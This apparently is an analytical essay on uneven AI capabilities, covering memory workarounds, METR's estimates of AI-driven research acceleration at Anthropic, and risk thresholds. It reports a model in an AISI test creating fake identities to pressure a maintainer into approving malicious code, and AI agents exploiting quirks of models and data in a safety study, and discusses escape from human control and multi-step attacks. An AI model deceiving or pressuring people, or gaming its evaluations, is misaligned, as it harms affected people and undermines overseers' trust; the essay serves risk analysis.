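The total more than doubled in two years, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an average can hide such a weakness. For example, a system with a total of 90 but no long-term memory would still be like a person with amnesia.

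They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system's strength makes up for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store what it learns can keep the whole history of a task in its context, and a model that recalls facts imprecisely can search the web. They think these workarounds make a system look more general than it is, and that long contexts will not be enough for work that builds on weeks of experience.

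If a model adds 10,000 tokens of notes after each task and rereads all its earlier notes before the next one, it rereads 450,000 tokens over ten tasks and about five billion over a thousand. Summaries and selective searches reduce the rereading, but then the model must decide what to keep and what to look up.

Note-taking has become a much more effective workaround since October 2025. Leading models now use notes to get better at *Earthborne Rangers*, so a score of zero would no longer describe what they can do in practice over a few dozen hours of play. The experts consulted for the Second Thoughts essay broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers, and expected that removing them would take significant changes of architecture. That may still be right for learning over a year on the job, but for shorter tasks, better note-taking already provides part of the learning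 and memory they had in mind.

Whether to count a contortion, such as a model's use of notes, depends on the question. An evaluator should disregard the notes when asking if the model has human-like memory, but count them when asking if it can finish a week-long project or carry out a week-long attack.

### Automated AI research

AI research is a special case because faster research could help close the other gaps. Models are still weak at choosing ideas and designing evaluations, but this may not slow research much. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found writing and running code to be a major bottleneck in machine learning. A model that is excellent at engineering could speed up research even if it never had a good idea, as long as its strengths match the steps that take the most time.

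METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Yet AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Research had sped up even though the weakness that Anthropic's February report had relied on largely remained.

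This does not settle whether the weakness will limit further acceleration. If the pace of research doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made research about 1.8 times as fast. It could have done so by making every part of the work 1.8 times as fast, which would give no sign of a bottleneck. Or it could have made 60% of the work four times as fast and given no help with the rest, such as choosing which experiments to run. The overall speedup would be about the same, but further improvement on that 60% could never make research more than 2.5 times as fast.

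The public evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. An eightfold increase in code alongside a doubled pace suggests that something other than coding now limits that pace, although the amount of code is a crude measure of useful work. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

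The measure has limits. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, it might not show a slowdown in progress on messier tasks.

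A small experiment avoids some of these problems by comparing people who do the same work. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But making a script run faster is a precise goal that a computer can check, so this experiment doesn't test the weak part either.

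Some forecasters had expected much less acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly double the earlier pace, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with companies' own records supports more caution.

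### Can research in a data center produce general ability?

Even fully automated AI research might leave many gaps open. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models get good at what they can practice, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practice most things. For example, the internet is full of advice about negotiation but has few records of what people did in real negotiations and how they turned out. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself.

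Reed thinks that neither more efficient learning nor simulations would solve this. No learner can use data that don't exist, and researchers in a data center, human or artificial, cannot tell whether a simulated customer behaves like a real one. Companies may learn what real customers want only by offering them a product. An isolated AI would therefore keep improving at its own tests without getting much better at anything else. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) On this view, AI will not become generally capable until companies have put it to work throughout the economy.

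An Anthropic experiment shows the problem on a small scale. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes Claude agents that outperformed people in a controlled study of AI safety methods. When Anthropic applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant. Anthropic acknowledged that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. However, it tested the commercial model with only one simple evaluation, and methods that people develop on small models often fail on larger ones too.

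Reed is probably right that most skills need feedback from the real world, but the resulting delay depends on how many attempts a model needs and how long each one takes. If a skill takes ten attempts, as *Earthborne Rangers* did, and each lasts three hours, a model can learn it in 30 hours of deployment. If each attempt is a two-year clinical trial that depends on the results of the last, ten attempts take 20 years. A model that learns quickly could therefore close some gaps within days of being deployed, while others would last for decades.

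Reed's argument also applies only to general superintelligence. A system could become superhuman at software, and therefore able to cause some kinds of harm, while remaining hopeless at clinical trials and negotiation.

### Danger without general competence

Morris and colleagues describe how an uneven profile of abilities can be dangerous in itself. A model that is very good at coding or science but poor at understanding its situation may pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. A model that is persuasive but bad at getting facts right poses a different risk from one that is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safeguards. In each case, the model gains the dangerous skill before the general competence that might keep it in check.

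Claude Mythos 5 seems to fit this description, since it is strong at programming but weak in research judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by AISI, the model created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The model's poor judgement clearly did not prevent this behavior, though nobody has shown that it was the cause.

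Gaps can also make a system safer. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with very uneven abilities may pose less risk of escaping human control than one with even abilities, because it cannot carry out a long and varied plan without people to fill in for its weaknesses. Gaps protect much less against misuse, because a person is already there to help.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four of them but only a 2% chance at the fifth. It would complete the attack alone 1.6% of the time. A criminal who can reliably do the fifth step and leaves the other four to the model would succeed 81% of the time. A new model with an 80% chance at the fifth step and the same chances at the other four would succeed alone 65% of the time, about 40 times as often as its predecessor.

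Such a change could come with little warning, since the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to near-perfect within six months. Morris and colleagues worry that an unexpected jump in AI systems' ability to find software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before their defenders are ready. They expect a similar pattern in employment. Jagged systems may mostly complement workers, while smoother ones could have little effect until they become cheaper than workers, and then replace workers quickly.

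Another danger is that people misjudge reliability. Someone who has watched a model solve hard mathematics problems will tend to trust it with a task that looks easy, such as counting the people in a photograph of a crowd, and may not check the answer. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish jaggedness profiles and have models warn users about their weak areas, but concede that this information might confuse people instead.

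### Average capability as a guide to risk

One objection to focusing on gaps is that average capability predicts risk better than any single weakness does. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and most serious harms require several skills at once. Morris and colleagues themselves treat a rising floor of general ability as an early sign of danger, since planning a biological attack takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. Individual gaps are also hard to predict. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on various properties, and found that simple, measurable properties poorly described where AI agents are strong.

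The objection is right about broad forecasts, because general trends are a better guide to roughly how capable models will be in a year than whether they can count cats. But averages are a poor guide to a threat that depends on one missing step. In the example of the five-step attack, improvement on that step raises the model's average chance per step only from 76% to 92%, but raises its chance of completing the attack from 1.6% to 65%.

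A safety claim that relies on a capability gap needs a warning well before the gap closes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For a gap that prevents misuse, developers could set such a threshold by testing each necessary step separately, with the best available harness and a person helping. The warning should go off before the only remaining protection is a single step that models fail.
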